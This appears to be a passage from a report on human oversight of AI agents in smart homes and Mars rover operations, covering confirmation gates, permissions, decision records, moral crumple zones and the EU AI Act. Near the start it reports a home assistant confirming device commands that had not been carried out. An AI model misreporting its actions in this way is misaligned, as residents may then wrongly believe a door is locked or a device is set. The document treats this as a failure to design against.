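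News reports describe failures in products that people already use. McNeal (2026), in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*, reported complaints from dozens of smartwatch users that Google's assistant confirmed device commands when nothing had happened. Two weeks later, Horne (2026), in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*, reported that the assistant was now refusing some home commands in cars, although Google said it had fixed the smartwatch problem. After a refusal, the user at least knows that the command failed and that, for example, a door is still unlocked. In November, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*, Google was still releasing reliability fixes, including for complex commands. We can't tell from complaints how common such failures are, but they do show that a home agent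 should report success only after checking the device.

### When to ask the resident

Every question costs the resident some attention. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *H* the harm if it is, and *Q* the cost of asking. If the resident always answers correctly, a question is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *Q*

Suppose answering a question takes five seconds and correcting the wrong lamp takes ten. The system should then ask only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be wrong. If unlocking the front door by mistake is as bad as losing ten hours, the system should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.014 percent, which in practice means always. Questions are also more disruptive at some times than at others. A water leak justifies waking someone at three in the morning, but a lamp does not.

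The formula overvalues asking questions because it leaves out approval fatigue. It also treats the household as one person, although the resident who answers may not be the one who suffers from a mistake. Finally, the system has to estimate *p* somehow.

Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, split each request into three choices. A model picks the room, then the device, then the operation, and gives each a probability. The software multiplies the three probabilities and refuses to act if the product is too low. With invented probabilities, "dim the balcony light" might score 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.94. In a home with one light in the living room and one on the balcony, "turn off the light" might score 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.48. Given the second request, three small language models that Masood and colleagues tried simply turned off the living room light. When asked to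 secure the front door for the night, the largest of the three produced a command to unlock it and then one to lock it.

On a dataset that changed the home and its description, Trail was right 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent for a model trained to write commands directly. However, the product used in its safeguard covers the room, the device and the operation, but not the value. In one example, the room was at 21°C, the user asked for it to be "a bit warmer", and Trail set the thermostat to 26°C. Capping how far one vague request can move the heating, perhaps at two degrees, would limit the size of such errors. When the software refuses a request, it could also ask which light the resident meant, since it has already scored both.

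An agent should look up what it can before it asks the resident. On ambiguous requests in *SMH-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when it had to respond at once from a summary of the home, and 91.3 percent when it could inspect the home step by step. Asking questions doesn't make up for weak reasoning, though. When Seo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 ask for clarification on vague complaints and gave it feedback after failures, its success rate rose only from 44 percent to at most 54 percent.

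### Which actions deserve a gate

*AdaHome* (2026) describes an assistant that asks for confirmation when a command is ambiguous. This helps with the two lights, but "unlock the front door" is clear and still dangerous if it comes from a television or a stranger at the window. Any check before the assistant acts therefore has to depend on the action as well as on how clear the request is.

*A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) proposes such a scale. Lighting and air conditioning can run automatically, while actions closer to safety or privacy, such as operating door locks, need stronger confirmation. It is a sensible start, but one device can need different treatment for different actions. Locking a door is usually harmless and unlocking it may not be. A household could begin with something like this:

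| Action | Ask first? | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a lamp on or off | No | – |
| Lock the front door | No, if people can still open it from inside | – |
| Unlock the front door | Yes, someone with permission | Keep it locked |
| Change the heating by a degree or two | No | – |
| Turn the heating off in freezing weather | Yes | Keep a minimum temperature |
| Turn on the oven with nobody in the kitchen | Yes | Leave it off |
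| Give an agreed medication reminder | No | Repeat it, then contact the person chosen beforehand |
| Change or cancel medication reminders | Yes, the resident and whoever manages the medication | Keep the old schedule |

The last column matters most at home, because residents are often asleep, in the shower or out of reach. Some defaults also need exceptions. For example, the front door must open from inside during a fire, regardless of what the software is waiting for.

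The same paper cites HearthNet, a system that rejects an agent's commands unless the agent holds an authorisation that expires after a set time. A resident could let the agent unlock the door for a plumber between 10:00 and 10:30, and wouldn't have to remember to withdraw the permission. A program outside the language model should enforce all of these gates, as with the ordering agent's budget. Hewitt's (2026) doctoral thesis on locally run home assistants includes such a check, which uses fixed rules to validate the model's control commands.

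### Residents who share a home but not control

A smart home often has several residents who disagree, and one of them usually runs the system. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) cites research by Geeng and Roesner on these "smart home drivers", who were usually men. They knew more about the devices, and the other residents depended on them to make changes. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, cites earlier research which found that whoever installs a device generally sets the terms of its use. This imbalance can follow existing inequalities. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) revisits a 2022 study which found that women had less power in Jordanian smart homes and that foreign domestic workers were marginalised.

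One resident can oversee a smart home system well while most of the household has no oversight of it. If that resident approves a heating schedule, that doesn't help someone else who is cold and can't change it. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of Taiwanese families, cites research in which automated heating made it harder for residents to act on changes in their comfort and routines.

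Product design often makes this worse. According to *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022), access control in shared homes can be so coarse that a person gets either complete access or none. A guest then has to choose between a cold room and the power to unlock the front door. It would be better to separate using a device, changing a rule and changing a limit:

- **Everyone in the home, including guests,** should be able to switch lights by hand, adjust the room they sleep in within a safe range, stop an automation that affects them and leave the house.
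- **Children** can have the same controls, with an adult's consent for the oven and for letting visitors in.
- **Adult residents** should all be able to read and pause the rules for shared rooms. A change to a limit that protects somebody, such as the minimum temperature in a baby's room, should reach the other adults before it takes effect.

Wall switches and buttons should provide as much of this as possible, because voice recognition is an unreliable basis for permissions. *Months after the promised change, Google Home is as unreliable* (2026), an opinion piece in Android Authority, describes a home speaker that sometimes recognises its owner's voice and sometimes treats the owner as a guest.

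Software can't settle a real disagreement between residents. If one person wants 19°C and another wants 22°C, a planner could average them to 20.5°C, but the household might prefer to heat one room more or take turns. The system can show that the two requests conflict and explain the trade-offs of each option. It shouldn't simply follow the latest request, since that favors whoever is most persistent.

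### The privacy cost of watching the house

Overseeing a system requires information about what it did, and in a home this information also reveals what people did. A lock's history that shows the agent let somebody in at 23:40 also shows when a teenager came home. *On the Principle of Accountability* describes parents who watch their children's arrivals this way, and landlords who can read smart-speaker transcripts. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) cites interviews in which parents and children had different preferences about surveillance at the front door. *Strangers in the Room* (2020) reports that some speakers keep a single log of every user's interactions. It also reports that people worry about devices that protect someone in care at the expense of that person's autonomy and privacy.

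Keeping the data at home solves part of the problem. *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) says that Home Assistant's AI features are optional and can run without any data leaving the house, and Trail runs entirely locally. This keeps the data off company servers, but not from the smart home driver, who may be the person another resident most wants privacy from.

Collecting less data helps protect residents' privacy. A sensor on the medicine drawer is a far less intrusive way to follow up a tablet reminder than a camera in the kitchen, though it can't show whether the person swallowed the tablet. To control the heating, the system must detect whether the spare room is occupied, but it doesn't have to identify who is in it. The system can also let residents see their own records without showing them each other's. An adult who lives with the system should know what it senses in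 each room and be able to refuse a sensor in their bedroom, even if the automation then works less well.

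## Recording decisions and assigning responsibility

A mission team or a household may discover days later that a machine did something nobody wanted. To find out why, they need to know what they asked for, what somebody approved and what changed afterwards. Without that information, people tend to blame whoever touched the system last.

### What a record must contain

Someone who wasn't there should be able to reconstruct a decision from the record alone. For the rover with the cold camera, the record needs seven kinds of information:

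| Information | Example | What it helps people find out |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and constraints in force, and who set them | Send the picture today; keep at least 15 percent charge | Whether the fault lay in the plan or the instructions |
| Versions of the software and its model | Planner 4.2, with a warming time of 40 minutes | Whether an update caused the problem |
| The plan as the reviewer saw it | Three steps, ending at minute 70 | What the person agreed to |
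| Alternatives | Driving closer would have missed the orbiter | Whether anyone considered a better option |
| Approval | The approver's name, the time, and the checks and images on the screen | What the approver could have known |
| Changes during execution | Warming took 55 minutes, so later steps moved by 15 | Whether the machine stayed within its limits |
| Outcome | Picture received; battery at 24 percent | Whether the decision worked |

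The reasons for a decision are the easiest part of the record to lose, because the machine doesn't need them to carry out the plan. Schnadt (2022) describes a system the Perseverance team uses to link the scientific rationale for an observation to its target, plan and data. The team can search these rationales later and uses them to hand work over from one sol to the next. People probably keep a record more carefully if their colleagues will need it the next day than if it is only for a possible inquiry.

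When people record their reasons also matters, because someone who explains a decision after it has gone wrong knows which risk turned out to be important and may misremember how obvious it was at the time.

For an agent built on a language model, the software version includes the model, its instructions, its tools and its harness. Running the same model again may give a different answer, so the record should contain the original output.

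### An entry for a dropped activity

An early finish can make Perseverance's scheduler drop an activity, as in the earlier example of two measurements that both need the rover's arm. In this invented entry for such a day, A is the more important measurement and B is the one the rover dropped:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity and purpose | B: measure the rock before the sun warms it, for the geology group |
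| Constraints | B starts at 10:00; A starts at 10:00 or 11:00 and needs the camera that a survey is using; both take an hour and need the arm |
| Software | Scheduler 2.1, heating table of 3 March |
| Forecast shown | Survey ends 10:15; B at 10:00; A at 11:00 |
| Alternative | Fix A at 11:00; the team declined, to keep two possible starts for A |
| Approval | J. Ortiz, 17:40, after seeing the forecast and a simulation with delays, but none with early finishes |
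| Change | Survey ended at 09:50; the scheduler moved A to 10:00 and dropped B |
| Software's reason | The arm was busy at B's only permitted start |
| Outcome | A succeeded; the geology group requested B again for the next sol |

A log containing only "B: no valid start time" would be accurate, but an engineer reading it would probably think B's narrow window was the whole problem. With the full entry, the engineer can rerun the scheduler with A fixed at 11:00 and see that B fits. B failed because the team let A move and the survey finished early.

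The entry also helps assign responsibility. The scheduler worked as designed, and Ortiz never saw the case that occurred, so whoever decided to simulate only delays bears more responsibility. If Ortiz had seen a simulation with an early finish and accepted the loss of B, the decision would have been Ortiz's.

### Reconstructing decisions made aboard a spacecraft

When Perseverance followed a fixed timetable, staff could use the plan they had sent as a good enough record of what the rover did. But now the planner changes the schedule during the day. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called AutoRML that copies the plan and corrects its times using the latest data from the rover. The team calls the result the "as-run" plan. According to Waldram, the planner specialist on each shift was at first responsible for producing it.

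The as-run plan gives the final times but not the revisions that led to them. A separate dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the day, with diagnostic data for each activity. Engineers would need the dashboard to explain why B disappeared.

Even these tools leave some numbers ambiguous. Hazelrig and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the mission still used three power models that nobody had reconciled. A record of the battery's charge should therefore specify whether the figure was measured or predicted, and which model produced it.

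Reconstructing what a spacecraft did is harder when it has more freedom and less contact with Earth. A fixed list of commands has one expected result, but an autonomous spacecraft may do any of several things that fit its instructions. Castano and colleagues designed two tools to help operators with this reconstruction on an imagined mission to Neptune. One groups thousands of simulated outcomes into clusters, and an operator picks the cluster closest to the data that came back. The operator can then list unpredicted events and predicted events that didn't happen. The other tool shows the tasks the spacecraft carried out, with messages about its decisions and, where possible, previews of the images that informed them.

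The spacecraft often can't send enough data for people to determine why it acted. Engineering data take transmission time away from scientific data, so it may be impossible to send the full state of the spacecraft every time it replans, or every image in which the software looked for an erupting plume. Castano and colleagues propose estimating the missing information from models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its software.

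Suppose the spacecraft looks for plumes ten times and reports none. There may have been no plumes, or somebody may have set the detector's threshold too high. Assume that a plume is visible on 30 percent of occasions, that a working detector finds 90 percent of plumes, and that a badly set one finds 10 percent. If the occasions are independent and there are no false alarms, the chances of ten negative reports are:

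- Working detector: (1 − 0.3 × 0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.043
- Badly set detector: (1 − 0.3 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.737

If engineers originally gave a bad setting a 5 percent chance, Bayes' rule raises it to

0.05 × 0.737 / (0.05 × 0.737 + 0.95 × 0.043) ≈ 47 percent

That is a good reason to test the detector. But if plumes are visible on only 5 percent of occasions, the same ten reports raise the chance to just 7 percent. Because the answer depends heavily on a guess about how often Triton's plumes are visible, a record should label the answer as an inference and include the assumptions behind it.

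The method models how goals lead to actions, which Castano and colleagues say works poorly for software that relies on rules of thumb. Engineers can instead run an exact copy of the flight software, which is more faithful but harder to interpret. The copy is probably the better choice for a simple scheduler like Perseverance's.

The six people who tried the mock-ups could compare predictions with simulated results. One engineer thought the predictions would help people guess what the planner had chosen before the full data arrived. However, the displays did not yet include the inferred values, so the study doesn't show whether operators would interpret them correctly.

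### Named approvers and moral crumple zones

One view is that a named approver preserves accountability however much the software does. The approver has to explain the decision and so has a reason to examine the plan, and the organisation can't simply blame the computer. US aviation works roughly this way. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that federal rules hold pilots responsible even while software controls the aircraft, and that courts have consistently upheld this. The same rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft, so pilots have power over what they are responsible for, at least formally.

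The opposing view is that this power may be mostly nominal. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. An organisation can create a moral crumple zone without intending to. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, a community of ethnographers who work in industry, notes in its summary of the idea that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest operator.

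The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows why the distinction matters. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at night with unreliable speed readings. They responded wrongly, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. "Pilot error" correctly describes part of this accident but leaves out the blocked sensors, the sudden handover and the pilots' lack of practice in such conditions.

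A milder version can occur in mission operations. Flawed heating data caused most of the activity failures that Waldram analysed. He says the automation that prepares these data is imperfect and needs manual review, which is prone to operator error. If a reviewer misses a bad number, calling it "operator error" is accurate but omits that the reviewer was there to make up for a known weakness in the software.

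Elish's argument is compatible with keeping the approver's name in the record. She wants people to locate responsibility accurately when several people and machines share control, which is impossible if nobody knows who approved what. It is a mistake to end the inquiry once the approver has been identified. Requiring someone to explain a decision is reasonable in almost every case, but blaming them for the result requires evidence that they could have decided differently.

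### When approval justifies responsibility

An approver can fairly take responsibility for a fault if they had the time, information and competence to find it, and real power to refuse the plan. If any one of these was missing, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever failed to provide it:

| Condition | Evidence to look for | Who answers if it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The deadline, and how many other requests were waiting | Whoever set the schedule |
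| Information | What the screen showed at the moment of approval | Whoever prepared the review |
| Competence | Training, and results on similar faults | Whoever gave the person the job |
| Power to refuse | Earlier refusals, and what happened after them | Whoever could overrule or punish a refusal |

Time is the easiest to check. A reviewer who gets 20 minutes for a plan with 100 activities has 12 seconds for each, which may be enough to notice an activity in the wrong place but not to recalculate its heating.

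The conditions apply to each fault separately, not to the plan as a whole. A reviewer may deserve no blame for a hidden error in the power model and full blame for approving a picture of the wrong rock when the right one was on the same screen. Missing information is also a weaker excuse if the approver knew it was missing. Someone who approves an unclear plan they could have refused without penalty is responsible for taking that chance.

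An approver's power to refuse is the hardest thing to judge from a record. If an approver has never refused anything, the plans may all have been good, or everyone may know that a refusal would delay the team by a day and lose the approver a promotion. If there have been refusals, the team can check what happened after the last few. If a manager reversed each one within an hour, the manager was the real approver, and the record should name them.

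In a large operation, nobody meets all four conditions for the whole plan. Around the time of Perseverance's landing, according to Hazelrig and colleagues, software checked about 60 of the mission's roughly 800 flight rules, and the teams checked others largely by hand. Whoever signed the final plan had to rely on those checks. The record should therefore name who vouched for each part, so that the last person to sign isn't held responsible for everyone else's mistakes.

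Zhu and Cai also distinguish the person or institution that gives an agent its authority from the operator who approves its actions and from the people it affects. In a home, these might be the resident who installed the agent, the resident who tapped "Accept", and a guest who is now locked out. The guest approved nothing but still needs a way to learn what happened, object and have the problem put right. Zhu and Cai warn that an approval request may arrive after the meaningful decision has been made. If the agent has already promised a buyer the old sofa, a resident who is asked to approve the collection time has little real choice.

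### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Their providers, the companies that develop or market them, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
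- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems in their work, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

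These duties cover three of the four conditions for responsibility fairly well. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how much time an overseer must have, although it is hard to call oversight effective without enough time. The logging duty also doesn't expressly require a reason for every decision, so a company could log many events and still be unable to explain a particular decision.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and safety components of critical infrastructure. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

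Most mission planners probably fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III doesn't list spacecraft operations, and the product laws in Annex I don't cover spacecraft as such. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes and AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A planner could still be high-risk if, for example, it assigned work to staff based on their behavior or personal traits.

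Most home agents probably fall outside it as well. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, which excludes simple trigger-action rules. Annex III's entry on heating and electricity covers safety components in managing the supply, not a living-room thermostat. But an agent that manages medication may count as a medical device, and one that infers residents' emotions from their faces or voices may fall under Annex III.

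Even then, a resident who uses the agent privately is not a deployer and has none of a deployer's duties, though a care company that runs the same agent in its clients' homes would be a deployer. Article 14 therefore does not legally bind most homes and missions, but they can still use it as a checklist.

### NASA's requirements on crew control

NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017) requires that a spacecraft's crew be able to monitor, operate and control it where necessary to carry out the mission, prevent a catastrophe or avoid an abort. The crew must also be able to override higher-level automation manually, unless the change to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

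That exception is sensible, but it means an astronaut may have no control during the most dangerous seconds of a flight. If something goes wrong then, the engineers who decided that the crew should not intervene have to answer for that choice. The requirements don't apply to Perseverance, which has no crew. They also guarantee only that astronauts can override the system, not that they understand it, so an astronaut with a confusing display could still become a moral crumple zone.

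### How accountability fails in practice

A typical approval record contains a name, a time and the word "approved". It shows that somebody pressed a button, but not what they saw or why they agreed. It is better to save the screen automatically and ask for a reason only when the approver accepts a known risk, waives a rule or refuses the plan. If people had to type a reason every time, they would soon enter stock phrases such as "looks fine". For a language-model agent, both the record and the monitoring should be based on the tools the agent used rather than on its own account of what it did.

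When people share an account, its records don't show who made each decision, as happened with the family whose heating log recorded only "the user". If a whole night shift uses one login, each person may also believe that someone else has checked the slope before a drive. The shift can share a screen for viewing plans, but each person should sign in separately to approve one. In a home, a personal code for unlocking the door or changing medication reminders would be enough. Recording who switched on every lamp would reduce privacy too much for the little benefit it would bring.

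Plans can also change after approval. Suppose an engineer notices a typing error after the approval meeting and changes a warming time from 14 minutes to 40. The correction is right, but it delays every later step, and the approver's name is attached to a plan they have never seen. Software can prevent this by storing a hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and refusing to send a file with a different hash. The engineer then has to ask for approval again, which should take only a minute if the screen shows the one number that changed and the steps it delays.

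A hash doesn't help if the approval was too broad. A resident who once tapped "always allow" for deliveries may have forgotten it a year later, when the agent opens the door to a company they have never heard of. Zhu and Cai recommend that lasting permissions have renewal conditions, audit records and a way to revoke them. The agent could ask again after three months, or whenever a new company appears, and show the resident how often it has used the permission.

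A team can test its records before it needs them. Every few months, someone picks five past decisions at random, including a dropped activity and a refusal, and gives the records to a colleague who wasn't involved. The colleague tries to work out who decided, what they knew and why the machine did what it did. If the colleague can answer a question only by phoning the person who was on shift, the record should have contained the answer.
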